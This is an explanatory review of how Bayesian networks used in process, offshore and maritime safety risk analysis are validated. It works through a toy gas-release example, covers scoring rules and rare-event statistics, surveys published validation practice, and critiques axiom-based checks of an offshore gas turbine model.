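# Validation and predictive performance of Bayesian networks in process, offshore and maritime safety

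## What a Bayesian network claims and how the claim can be tested

A Bayesian network models several uncertain quantities using a diagram, in which arrows usually run from causes to effects, and tables that give the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) traces the method to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who devised it in 1985 to model how people draw one coherent conclusion from many sources of evidence. Engineers now use these networks to estimate the risk of fires, explosions and collisions at chemical plants, on offshore installations and on ships. Researchers have also built them for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause.

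In process, offshore and maritime safety, Bayesian networks are used in quantitative risk analysis, which gives numerical estimates of the frequency and consequences of accidents. Companies and regulators use this analysis when they design, license and run hazardous plants, but Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found comparatively little academic research on whether it is valid. A network produces a probability whether or not its inputs are accurate, so anyone relying on the result needs to know whether and how it was checked.

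### A gas-release network

In an example plant, flammable gas may leak, and a detector, if it works, shuts off the equipment that could ignite the gas. Three nodes describe this situation, each with two states: leak or no leak (L), detector failed or working (F), and explosion or no explosion (E). Arcs (arrows) run from L and F to E, so L and F are the parents of E, and E is their child. No path along the arrows may lead from a node back to itself.

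Every node carries a conditional probability table. A node without parents needs a single number: let a leak have probability 0.01 a year, and let the detector be out of order with probability 0.05. The explosion node needs a number for each combination of its parents' states. (All the figures are invented.)

| Leak | Detector | Probability of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | working | 0.01 |
| yes | failed | 0.2 |
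| no | working | 0 |
| no | failed | 0 |

Together, the diagram and the tables determine the probability of every possible state of the plant. The joint distribution factorises, so the probability of a plant state is the product of the probabilities of each node's state given the states of its parents.

P(L, F, E) = P(L) × P(F) × P(E | L, F)

The vertical bar means "given". An explosion can happen in two ways. The probability of a leak, a working detector and an explosion is 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.000095, and the probability of a leak, a failed detector and an explosion is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001. The sum is 0.000195, or 1.95 explosions in 10,000 years of operation.

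We can use the same figures to calculate how likely it is that the detector had failed if an explosion has happened. Bayes' theorem divides the probability of an explosion with a failed detector by the total probability of an explosion, which gives 0.0001 / 0.000195, or about 51%. Before the explosion, the probability of a failed detector was 5%. Much of the method's appeal to accident investigators is that it lets them reason from effects back to causes.

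The saving in numbers is slight for three nodes but grows quickly with the size of the network. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, illustrate the method with a fictitious cancer patient and five yes-or-no variables. A full list of joint probabilities for these variables takes 31 independent numbers, but their network takes 11 because five of the ten pairs of variables have no arc between them.

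Literature and databases seldom provide all the probabilities a network needs in the right form. Coupé and colleagues observe that medical papers often report how frequently a disease produces a symptom but not how frequently the symptom appears without the disease. A plant's records have the same gap if they include explosions but not the leaks that dispersed harmlessly. Analysts then fill the gaps with specialists' judgement, a practice known as expert elicitation. In one common form, the analyst asks the specialist to imagine a hundred cases, such as a hundred undetected leaks, and state how many would ignite. Coupé and colleagues warn that this technique may produce highly inaccurate answers, and imagining a hundred cases is a coarse way to estimate probabilities of a few in 10,000.

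### Verification, validation and three kinds of claim

Verification checks that a model matches its specification and computes correctly, while validation checks that it represents the real system well enough for its stated use. Suppose an analyst enters the explosion table with two values swapped, 0.2 for a working detector and 0.01 for a failed one. The software will return 19 in 10,000, nearly ten times the intended figure, without an error message. Verifying the result by hand will expose the mistake, but it cannot establish that leaks at this plant really occur once in a hundred years. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues make a similar distinction, though they describe validation more narrowly as estimating the accuracy of the network's predictions. Other frameworks divide validity into several types and admit more kinds of evidence.

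Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on the scientific quality of risk assessment, defines reliability as the consistency of the "measuring instrument", by which he means the analysts, experts, methods and procedures. He defines validity as success in measuring what the assessment set out to measure. An assessment can be reliable without being valid, because two teams that use the same wrong leak frequency can reach the same wrong result.

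Validation also needs a target, since a network makes at least three claims about the world and they can fail independently.

The diagram encodes assumptions about how the variables depend on each other. The gas-release network has no arc between the leak and the detector, which implies that a failed detector is no more common during a leak than at other times. If neglected maintenance caused both, the detector might be out of order in 30% of leaks but still only 5% of the time overall. Separate logs of leaks and detector tests would look the same as if the two were independent, but the explosion probability would be 0.01 × (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 6.7 in 10,000, more than three times the network's figure.

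A network also ranks causes, and many users care most about this ranking because they use it to decide where to spend money. The ranking can be right even when the absolute numbers are badly wrong. If leaks in fact occur once in ten years, the network's explosion probability is ten times too low, but a failed detector still figures in 51% of explosions, since the leak probability cancels out of the ratio. The ranking can also be wrong when the total is right. If the explosion probabilities were changed to 0.018 with a working detector and 0.048 with a failed one, the yearly total would still be 1.95 in 10,000, so even a perfect record of explosion frequencies could not be used to distinguish the two versions. But a failed detector would then figure in only 12% of explosions, and a detector that never failed would remove 8% of the explosion risk, compared with 49% under the original table.

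The claim about absolute probabilities is the most demanding. A regulator who compares a probability of 1.95 in 10,000 with a legal limit, or an insurer who uses it to set a premium, needs the number itself to be about right.

Sensitivity analysis is the most commonly reported check on Bayesian networks, but it tests these claims only indirectly. The analyst varies one probability at a time over a plausible interval and records how far the output moves. Coupé and colleagues proposed it chiefly to aid elicitation. The analyst starts with rough guesses, finds the ones that most affect the output, and uses the experts' limited time to refine those. For the gas-release network, doubling the leak probability doubles the explosion probability, and doubling the 0.2 entry for undetected leaks raises it by 51%. With the altered table, doubling the corresponding entry raises it by only 12%. Both results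 are correct for their models, but neither calculation uses observed leaks, so sensitivity analysis cannot show which table describes the plant. Axiom tests, which check that the output moves in the expected direction and by consistent amounts when inputs change, can reveal absurd behaviour in a model but have the same limit.

*Metrics for evaluating performance and uncertainty of Bayesian network models* lists measures of prediction performance, which involve outcomes, separately from measures of sensitivity, which do not.

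### Comparing predictions with outcomes

An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with outcomes not used to build or adjust the model. An analyst might estimate the probability tables from 900 recorded leaks and then predict which of another 100 ignited. Cross-validation repeats this test so that every record is used for testing. *Bayesian networks and cross-validation*, a guide to the statistical software package bnlearn, describes the k-fold version, which divides the data at random into k subsets and uses each in turn to test a model fitted to the other k − 1. With 1,000 records and k = 10, the analyst fits ten models, each to 900 records, and tests each on the remaining 100. Ten is the customary value of k, and *What is an optimal value of k in k-fold cross-validation* (Marcot and Hanea, 2021) examines which value works best for networks with discrete states.

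Cross-validation will not reveal events missing from a source of safety data, because the held-out records come from the same source as the rest. If a company never reports small leaks, they are missing from all ten subsets.

For rare events, the share of held-out cases in which the most probable state came true is a nearly useless measure. At the example's rate, a model for which "no explosion" is always the most probable state is right in 99.98% of plant-years, and its score is the same whether the explosion probability is 0.0002 or 0.4. Better measures use the probabilities themselves, and they separate two properties.

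Calibration means that events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases: of 200 leaks to which the network assigns an ignition probability of 0.2, about 40 should ignite. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so nobody can read it off the model alone. (Some modellers use the same word for a model's fit to the data that built it, which is no out-of-sample test at all.)

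Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. If a model gives three leaks ignition probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.01 and only the first ignites, its discrimination is perfect. It would also be perfect with probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001, because discrimination depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Good discrimination therefore does not show that the probabilities themselves are accurate. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The gas-release network would score about 0.74 on leaks that behave exactly as its tables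 state, and it would score the same if all its ignition probabilities were ten times too small. A model that gave every leak the average ignition probability, 0.0195, would be calibrated over the whole set but would score only 0.5.

Two scores combine the properties in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecast probability that a leak ignites is 0.2, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it ignites and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the same leak, it is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the leak ignites and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not. Lower is better for both scores. Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign and sum the Brier score over all categories, which doubles it for a yes-or-no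 event. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), lower-is-better is the preferred form in most of the more recent literature. Readers who compare published scores have to check which form was used.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. If undetected leaks ignite 20% of the time, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A forecast of 0.1 or 0.3 has an expected score of 0.17.

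For rare events, though, the two scores can penalize the same error very differently. If the true explosion probability is 0.00195 a year, ten times the network's figure of 0.000195, the error worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.16%, because that score squares a very small difference. It worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 19%. The logarithmic score also has no upper limit. If an event occurs to which the model gave probability zero, the penalty is infinite. The gas-release network would receive that penalty if an explosion occurred without a leak, from a source the diagram omitted. The *bn.cv* function in bnlearn offers a version of the logarithmic score as a standard measure for held-out data.

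A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Gneiting and Raftery describe a skill score that is 0 for a simple reference forecast, typically the historical average, and 1 for a perfect forecast. For leaks that follow its probability tables exactly, the gas-release network has an average Brier score of 0.0174, compared with 0.0191 for a constant forecast of 0.0195, so its skill score is 9%. Even a network with every number correct can have a low skill score, because most of what determines whether a particular leak ignites is outside the model. Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations. A model tested on safer plants may score better than one tested on more dangerous plants even if its forecasts are worse.

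Each of these measures is an estimate. *Bootstrap confidence intervals over validation results (2016)* recommends reporting a network's accuracy with a confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test cases at random and measuring the accuracy on each sample. With few test cases the interval is wide, which is a sign that more cases are needed to support the accuracy figure.

### Why rare accidents resist direct testing

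All of this requires observed outcomes, which are scarce when accidents are rare. At the network's rate of 1.95 explosions per 10,000 plant-years, 1,000 plant-years of operation (fifty plants for twenty years, say) would yield 0.195 explosions on average. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.195), or 82%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still e^(−1.95), or 14%. A clean record over 1,000 plant-years therefore favours the network's figure over the higher rate by a factor of about six, which is too weak to rule the higher rate out. The same record would slightly favour a model in which explosions never happen over the network.

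An accident would not settle the matter either. The probability of exactly one explosion in 1,000 plant-years is 16% at the network's rate and 28% at ten times that rate. A single explosion would therefore favour the higher rate by less than two to one, which is too weak to refute or confirm the network.

When a record contains no events, the conventional upper bound on the event rate is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For n units of exposure, setting e^(−rate × n) equal to 0.05 gives a rate of 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations has shown, at the 95% level, only that the risk is below about 1%.

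For the plant, 1,000 plant-years without an explosion put an upper bound of 0.003 a year on the explosion rate, about fifteen times the predicted rate of 0.000195. Lowering the bound to the predicted rate would take 3/0.000195, or about 15,400, plant-years without an explosion. But if the network is right, that many plant-years will contain three explosions on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%.

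If the three explosions do occur, the formula in Idaho National Laboratory's *The Classical (Frequentist) Analysis Implemented in RADS*, which covers records with and without events, gives a 90% confidence interval from about a quarter of the predicted rate to 2.6 times that rate. That is respectable agreement for a risk model, but it requires 15,400 plant-years of records and assumes that all the plants are alike and stayed the same throughout.

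Parts of the network are easier to test than the whole. The same 1,000 plant-years that produce almost no explosions produce ten leaks on average, which is enough to estimate the leak rate at between about 0.005 and 0.017 a year. Routine detector tests can establish the detector's failure probability in much less time. If operators also record the detector's state at each leak, they can test the assumption behind the missing arc, that leaks and detector failures are independent. If it holds, three failed detectors in ten leaks would occur only about 1% of the time. The remaining entry, the 0.2 probability of an explosion after an undetected leak, is hard to test because such leaks occur only about once in 2,000 plant-years, yet they account for just over half of the predicted explosion risk.

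## What reviews of the published networks report about validation

Several reviewers have collected the published models, and some have counted how often authors tried to validate them. The main count for ships and offshore installations is in *Application of bayesian network in the maritime industry* (Animah, 2024), which Tecklenburg and Sill Torres (2025) summarise in *Validation of Human Centred Bayesian Networks*. Animah found 115 relevant journal articles from 2000 to 2022, of which 76 included some kind of validation, usually by a single method. Sensitivity analysis was by far the most common, with 55 uses. Authors used cross-validation, comparison with earlier models and expert judgement much less often.

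A third of the articles (39 of 115) reported no validation, and nearly half used sensitivity analysis, which involves no observed accidents. Twenty-one articles reported some validation but no sensitivity analysis. If all 21 had included a test on held-out records, they would make up 18% of the literature, but some probably relied on expert judgement or an earlier model instead. A few articles may also have combined sensitivity analysis with cross-validation, so these totals do not give the exact share of networks compared with outcomes.

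Most of the maritime networks also seem to be recent. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres report about 78 journal papers on them between 2018 and 2022. If they counted as Animah did, two thirds of the articles appeared in the last five of the 23 years. This left little time to compare the predictions with new accidents.

*Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries* (Zerrouki, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues, 2019) reviews 160 publications on chemical plants from 2006 to 2018. The reviewers searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, Thomson Reuters and Algeria's national documentation system for terms such as "Bayesian network", "chemical plants" and "process safety", and excluded conference papers and book chapters. They sorted the articles by year, journal, country, application and type of network but did not record validation, so the review does not show how many of the networks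 were tested.

Zerrouki and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks "have proven their effectiveness" over three older methods: fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures; event trees, which follow its consequences forward; and bow-ties, which join the two. By effectiveness they mean that a network can update its probabilities on new evidence and represent dependencies between events. A network can do both even if its leak rate is badly wrong, so this conclusion is not a finding about validity.

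Many of the analysts in this group drew a fault tree, event tree or bow-tie and then converted it into a network, which saved them much of the work of designing a diagram and filling in its probability tables. If the network reproduces the tree's result, the analyst has verified the conversion, but any cause missing from the tree will also be missing from the network.

A few research groups also wrote many of the 160 articles, so a count of validation methods in this literature would depend heavily on those groups' habits. Canadian authors contributed to 70 articles, and one group at Memorial University of Newfoundland wrote more than 86% of those, or about 60, which is over a third of the whole collection. One group at Delft University of Technology wrote all 26 Dutch articles.

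Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2021) covered other models as well as Bayesian networks in *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*. They reviewed 151 articles published in *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019. Their Web of Science search required one of "safety", "risk", "reliability" and "resilience", and one of "model", "method", "approach" and "framework". For each article, they recorded the type of model, the industry, the country, the stage of the system's life, the safety concept, any validation approach, and the term used for validation.

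They then tested whether the rate of validation was related to model type, industry, country, life-cycle stage or safety concept, and found no relationship. The p-values ran from 0.50 to 0.60, so differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance 50% to 60% of the time if no real relationship existed. The result gives no reason to think that authors in any one industry, or using any one type of model, validate more often than others, but it is only weak evidence that they all validate at the same rate. For example, if authors tended to validate 60% of models of one type and 45% of the rest, a conventional test on 30 models of that type and 121 others would detect the difference only about one time in three.

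Sadeghi's doctoral thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, includes one empirical study of academic work and another of industry. Sadeghi concludes that validation "is not a common practice among researchers" and that practitioners find it difficult because they lack clear guidance. The first finding is hard to reconcile with Animah's figures, in which two thirds of the maritime articles had some validation. The gap may arise partly because the fields differ and partly because the reviewers counted different things as validation.

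### What "validated" can mean in these counts

Tecklenburg and Sill Torres summarise a framework that Pitchforth and Mengersen proposed in 2013 for validating networks built from expert judgement. It includes seven types of validity. For four of these, the analyst compares the network with other networks to look for a fit with published models, similar behaviour, similar structure or informative differences. Two more, face validity and content validity, rely on experts and the literature. Only predictive validity concerns agreement between the network and the system it represents.

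Even predictive validity can be assessed without an observed outcome. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres list four methods of establishing it: an interview in which an expert goes through the network, a sensitivity test, a check that favourable and unfavourable conditions move the result in the right direction, and a comparison with a past accident. They applied all four to a network for damage to an offshore wind farm's cable. Only the comparison requires an observed outcome, so an author who varied a few probabilities and watched the output could claim, within this framework, to have examined predictive validity.

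A tally of validated models combines different kinds of validation. Suppose three teams each publish a version of the gas-release network. One team doubles the leak probability and sees the explosion probability double. Another shows the diagram to an engineer, who agrees with it. The third predicts which of 100 held-out leaks ignited. A reviewer would record three validated networks, although only the third team compared its predictions with actual outcomes. The reviewer would also give equal weight to a cross-validation on 40 records and one on 40,000.

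Safety researchers recognise three basic ways to validate a risk analysis: comparing it with operating experience at similar installations, comparing it with a parallel analysis of the same installation, and having technical experts examine it. Sensitivity analysis, the most common check on the maritime networks, is not one of these three methods.

Authors also validate for different reasons. Sadeghi and Goerlandt discuss three: to establish confidence in a model, to identify more hazards, and to bring the model's output closer to empirical data. An expert who reads through a network may well notice a hazard that its builders forgot, but can do little to bring its output closer to empirical data without records of leaks, fires or collisions.

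Selective publication distorts the counts in more than one direction. An operating company may compare a network with its own incident log every year and never publish the comparison, so the literature shows less testing than there is. Researchers whose network failed a test may drop the network or leave out the test, which makes the published tests look more favourable than the full set would. A later team may also test a network that its builders published without any check, but a reviewer who counts article by article will still list the original as unvalidated.

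### The evidence on quantitative risk analysis as a whole

Bayesian networks are one of several methods of quantitative risk analysis, and the wider field has the same problem. Goerlandt and colleagues found little research on its validity. Their review examines what theorists mean by validity, which features and frameworks help to validate a particular analysis, and what claims people make for quantitative risk analysis and on what evidence.

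Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) examined the claims one by one in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*. They searched the web for the names of risk analysis techniques paired with words such as "validation", "empirical" and "effectiveness", then queried mailing lists and followed citations from papers that recommended the techniques. They found very little direct evidence for or against the claims. Claims by critics of the method were no better supported than those by its defenders. One author had written that fault trees underestimate risk, "often by many orders of magnitude", but Rae and colleagues traced the statement to a hypothetical assertion with no data behind it.

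The strongest claim they considered is that the estimate of total risk is accurate enough to support correct decisions. A few analysts have compared estimates directly with outcomes, for example in NASA's risk assessment of the space shuttle and in reliability updates by the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These comparisons cover frequent events, typically subsystem failures. The Commission's analysts also feed the observed outcomes back into their larger calculations, so its studies are not independent evidence that the calculations are accurate.

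Rae and colleagues had no direct tests of the total, so they considered precision, which accuracy requires. A method is precise only if different people who apply it to the same system get similar answers. Independent teams with the same data on the same plant have often differed by a factor of more than a thousand. If two estimates are a thousandfold apart, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 32 or more. Rae and colleagues conclude that the accuracy claim is false.

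That verdict applies to the practice in general, not to any single analysis. One of the disagreeing teams may have been nearly right, but a regulator who receives only one report can't tell from the number whether it came from that team. Because nobody can check the result directly, the analyst has to show that the work was done in a way that usually gives trustworthy answers. That argument can succeed only if someone knows which ways of working do.

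Rae and colleagues sorted the known flaws of risk assessments into levels. At the lowest level, the record is too incomplete for a reader to reconstruct what the analysts did, for instance because they omitted their sources or never stated the system's boundary. At the next level, the analysis introduces errors larger than the uncertainty it was meant to measure, perhaps because the analysts ignored human error, software or natural disasters. A Bayesian network published without any account of where its probabilities came from would stay at the lowest level, however many sensitivity analyses accompanied it. Rae and colleagues describe their scheme as a hypothesis that needs evaluation.

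A more modest claim is that putting numbers on risk makes plants safer than unquantified methods do, even if the total is inaccurate. In 2004 Apostolakis defended quantitative analysis against scepticism in the popular press without defending the total. He argued that analysts need numbers to decide which accident scenarios deserve priority, to communicate with the people affected, to combine knowledge from different disciplines and to find out where more research is needed. Rae and colleagues consider the claim that numbers improve safety plausible but untested, because no one has compared the results with those of a control group that did not quantify risk. Setting priorities also depends on ranking the causes correctly, and a network can rank them wrongly even when its total is correct. Rae and colleagues accept that the analysis has some use, but they point out that it is slow and expensive,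 and that some use would not be enough to justify it.

### Whether prediction is the right standard

Some risk theorists would object to judging a network by how close its estimate is to the true value. Aven and Heide (2009) argue in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* that the meaning of validity depends on how the analyst interprets probability.

On the relative-frequency reading, a probability is a fact about the world. The gas-release plant's explosion probability is the fraction of plant-years that would contain an explosion across an endless supply of similar plants. The network's figure, 1.95 in 10,000, estimates that fraction and may be right or wrong. Aven and Heide's criterion V1 suits this reading because it defines validity as the accuracy of the risk numbers compared with the underlying true risk. According to Rae and colleagues, Aven and Heide think that traditional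 frequency estimates are unlikely to satisfy V1 in practice. They also think that a variant called the probability of frequency approach, in which the analyst expresses degrees of belief about the unknown fraction, certainly cannot satisfy it.

In the Bayesian interpretation, a probability expresses the assessor's own uncertainty, and there is no true probability for it to match. Despite its name, a Bayesian network fits either interpretation, because the arithmetic is the same whether the tables hold frequencies or degrees of belief. Under Aven and Heide's criterion V2, which follows the Bayesian interpretation, an analysis is valid if its probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty about the unknown quantities. An explosion next year would not prove that the analyst was wrong to assign a probability of 1.95 in 10,000. But an analyst who believes that neglected maintenance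 causes both leaks and detector failures would fail V2 by leaving out the arc that represents this belief.

Aven (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, gives probability a less central role. He defines risk by events, their consequences and the uncertainties about both, and treats probability as one way to describe it. On this view, a reviewer has reason to examine what the assessors knew as well as the probability they gave, because two assessors can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts.

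Rosqvist (2010) replied to Aven and Heide in *On the validation of risk analysis*. He agreed with some of their points about their four validation criteria and proposed different interpretations of others, particularly for systems where accidents are improbable but very damaging. His main suggestion was that validation depends on the expert's mental model, the picture of the system that the expert uses to judge probabilities.

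This suggestion is practical for a network built from expert judgement, because the diagram partly records that picture. An interviewer can go through it arc by arc and ask what is missing. But experts can only report what they know. An engineer who has never seen poor maintenance disable a detector may describe their uncertainty accurately and still omit an arc that would more than triple the explosion probability.

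When there are many outcomes to check, the two readings lead to much the same tests. An assessor who gives honest degrees of belief about thousands of leaks will soon have a track record. If half of the leaks rated at 0.2 ignite, most people would stop relying on that assessor, whatever they think a probability is. The disagreement matters most for rare accidents, because too few occur to build such a record.

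It matters there because regulators use the numbers to decide whether a plant is legal. Suppose the law allows a plant no more than 10 explosions in 10,000 years of operation. One assessor estimates 1.95 explosions over that period and another, with different experience, estimates 19.5. Both estimates may satisfy V2, but the plant is legal only under the first. The regulator must choose between them, and the safety of the people living nearby depends on how often such plants actually explode.

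Rae and colleagues argue that risk assessments need to be accurate because of how they are used. They surveyed real risk assessment reports and identified eight purposes, of which five require an accurate total: classifying a risk, responding to public concern, choosing between designs, comparing a risk with a target, and accepting or rejecting it as public policy. To show that a system meets a target, the total error in the estimate must be smaller than the distance between the estimate and the target. If an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8, an underestimate of more than 0.2, a quarter of the estimate, would pass a system that should fail. In NUREG-1150, a study of five American reactors, the estimated chance of an early death for an individual was a tenth of the target at two of them, so the true chance there could be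 nearly ten times the estimate and still meet the target.

The two sides differ less on this point than in their definitions. Aven and Heide hold that very wide confidence intervals are incompatible with high validity, and that the acceptable width depends on the context. Rae and colleagues take that context from the decision being made. They also acknowledge that a numerical target is seldom the only criterion, since engineers also review designs and look for common causes of failure. But an analyst who compares an estimate with a legal limit and declares the plant acceptable has made a prediction about the plant, whichever interpretation of probability the analyst adopts.

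How much evidence the decision needs also depends on how far the estimate is from the limit. With a limit of 10 in 10,000, the gas-release network's figure could be too low by a factor of five without changing the decision. Omitting the arc for shared maintenance would not change it, since the corrected figure is 6.7 in 10,000, but a leak rate ten times too low would. By the rule of three, bringing the upper bound on the explosion rate down to the network's figure would take 15,400 plant-years without an explosion. Bringing it down to the limit would take 3,000, and that record would support the plant's case equally well without a network.

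## An offshore gas turbine network checked by axioms and sensitivity analysis

Loughney, Wang and Matellini, in *Applying a Bayesian Network methodology to an offshore gas turbine*, modelled a turbine that drives an electricity generator on an oil platform. They claim only "partial validity" for the network, but publish enough of its results for readers to check that claim.

The layout is based on Thistle Alpha, a North Sea platform. If the turbine runs faster than its design speed, its blades may shear off, pierce the casing and hit the riser, a pipe that brings gas aboard. The exciter, a one-tonne part on the end of the generator's shaft, may also break loose and go through a wall into a drum of high-pressure gas. If an electrical overload then produces an arc or a hot cable, the escaping gas may ignite.

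The network has 17 nodes. It starts with four faults (a control system failure, a sudden loss of load, a voltage control failure and a short circuit) and ends with a node whose states are fire, explosion and neither. One node between them, "Fault Detection & Shutdown", stands for all the sensors, circuit breakers and shutdown equipment.

The probabilities come from the Offshore Reliability Database, the British Health and Safety Executive, an oil and gas industry association, published studies and earlier risk assessments. Loughney and colleagues filled gaps in these sources with subjective reasoning and two kinds of logic gate. In a noisy-OR gate, the child can occur only if at least one parent does, and each combination of parents has its own probability of producing it. In a noisy-AND gate, the child can occur only if every parent is in the required state. An ignition source, for example,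 requires an overloaded switchboard and no shutdown.

With no evidence entered, the network gives a 16.08% probability that the turbine runs overspeed and a probability of about one in 23 billion that an explosion occurs. Loughney and colleagues give no unit of time for these figures, so nobody could compare them with an operating log. They also warn that the absolute numbers are not significant and only show that the model is practicable.

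They then ran four test cases, setting selected nodes to 100% and recording how the others changed. The first two cases covered the initial faults and the resulting overspeed and overload conditions. In the third, a gas release or an ignition source alone left an explosion very unlikely, but both together raised its probability to 0.58%, at least 10,000 times the figure for either alone. In the fourth, they assumed a fire and worked backwards. The probabilities of a gas release, an ignition source and an overload all rose to 100%, and the probability of a shutdown fell to zero.

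The network's design guaranteed some of these results. Its noisy-AND gate specifies that an ignition source needs an overload and no shutdown, so finding both conditions after every fire verifies that the software applied the gate but provides no evidence about how fires start on platforms.

### The three axioms

Loughney and colleagues say a full validation would require close monitoring of the real equipment, which they consider impractical, so they use three axioms instead. "Prior" means before evidence is entered, and "posterior" means after.

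1. A small increase or decrease in the prior probabilities of a parent node should produce a relative increase or decrease in the posterior probabilities of the child.
2. When a parent's probabilities vary, the magnitude of its influence on the child should stay consistent.
3. The total influence of varying a whole set of attributes should always be greater than the influence of varying only some of them.

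The second axiom has no measure of consistency, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a failure. Loughney and colleagues report no separate calculation for any of the three axioms. They conclude in a short paragraph that the network's behaviour in the test cases satisfies all three.

The turbine study cites three works for the procedure. The earliest, *The use of Bayesian network modelling for maintenance planning* (Jones, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2010), concerns failure rates in manufacturing. Jin Wang is an author of both that paper and the turbine study, so the procedure has stayed partly within one research group. A chapter with the same title appears in *A Risk-Based Maintenance Methodology of Industrial Systems* (Jones, 2009), a doctoral thesis from the same university, where the example is a filter bag in a carbon black factory. Filter bags fail often enough to leave a maintenance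 record, but platform explosions are too rare to leave a similar one.

Another example in the thesis shows how little a sensitivity analysis can test when it varies the inputs only slightly. To validate a model of environmental costs, Jones changed two cost inputs by 5% and 10%. A 10% increase raised the result from £50,406 to £55,447, also 10%, and left the recommended inspection interval at 13 days. An earlier version of the model, based on rougher estimates from experts, had given £27,624 and 11 days. Changing how the experts were questioned had raised the result by 82%, far outside the range that the sensitivity analysis covered.

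Researchers have also applied the axioms to networks for ships. *Validation of risk analysis for ship collision in narrow waters* (*Ocean Engineering*, 2021) combines a Bayesian network with fuzzy logic and uses three axioms to validate the results. Fuzzy logic lets a judgement belong partly to several categories. One of Jones's experts, for instance, gave a cost of plant damage that belonged 0.28 to one cost band and 0.72 to the next. Fuzzy logic can represent vagueness in an expert's estimate of a collision probability, but the estimate may also be wrong, and axioms cannot detect that.

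The procedure was still in use in 2026. In *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks*, Loughney, Yildiz and colleagues prescribe the three axioms for a network of accidents in the Dover Strait and add two accident case studies. One is the 2013 grounding of the tanker *Ovit*. The network draws on accidents in the same strait from 2004 to 2020, so the *Ovit* grounding may be among the cases used to build it. Entering what was known before the voyage raised the probability of grounding by 4%, or by 18% once the modellers removed the ship's type and age. They had reasons for removing them, but they already knew the outcome, which weakens the comparison as a test.

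### What the axioms let through

The gas-release network from the first section is small enough to check by hand. The table shows the results of applying the axioms to three versions: the original, one with the leak probability divided by ten, and one with explosion probabilities of 0.018 when the detector works and 0.048 when it fails. Results are in explosions per 10,000 plant-years.

| Change to the inputs | Original | Leak probability ten times lower | Altered explosion table |
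|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.950 | 0.195 | 1.950 |
| Leak probability up 10% | 2.145 | 0.2145 | 2.145 |
| Detector failure up 10% | 2.045 | 0.2045 | 1.965 |
| Both up 10% | 2.250 | 0.2250 | 2.162 |

Every version passes, because each increase in a cause raises the explosion probability and increasing both causes raises it more than increasing either alone. In the first two versions, the relative increases are also identical, at 10% for the leak, 4.9% for the detector and 15.4% for both. A plant owner could therefore understate the risk tenfold and get the same test results.

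The third version also passes, although the detector has a much smaller effect in it. The axioms require each cause to have an effect in the right direction but do not specify its size.

These checks do catch some mistakes. If an analyst swaps the two explosion probabilities, a working detector makes an explosion more likely. Raising the detector's failure probability by 10% then lowers the result from 19.05 to 18.96 in 10,000, and the analyst can spot the swap because the result should have risen. If the analyst instead enters 0.01 in both rows, changing the detector's failure probability has no effect on the result, which is a sign that a row needs attention.

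However, someone has to notice when a probability moves in the wrong direction, and Loughney and colleagues explained away one such result in their turbine study. When they entered a "potential for overspeed", the probability that the turbine actually ran overspeed fell from 16.08% to 5.20%. A control system failure lowered it to 13.6%, and a control failure with a loss of load lowered it to 11.97%. They attribute the fall to the shutdown equipment, which is more likely to act when there is a fault.

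That cannot be the whole explanation, because equipment that catches 71% of faults can make a fault less dangerous but cannot make a faulty turbine safer than a sound one. Yet the published figures imply that a turbine with no potential for overspeed has a 16.7% probability of running overspeed, more than three times the figure for a turbine with that potential.

The cause seems to be the merged detection node. In all seven reported combinations of overspeed and overload faults, the probability of overspeed is 18.1% of the probability that the detection node is "No". But "No" covers both a fault that the sensors missed and a turbine with nothing wrong, and the network treats both as dangerous. Each arc looks sensible alone, since a fault makes a shutdown more likely and a shutdown makes overspeed less likely, so the error appears only when the analyst follows the whole chain from fault to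 overspeed.

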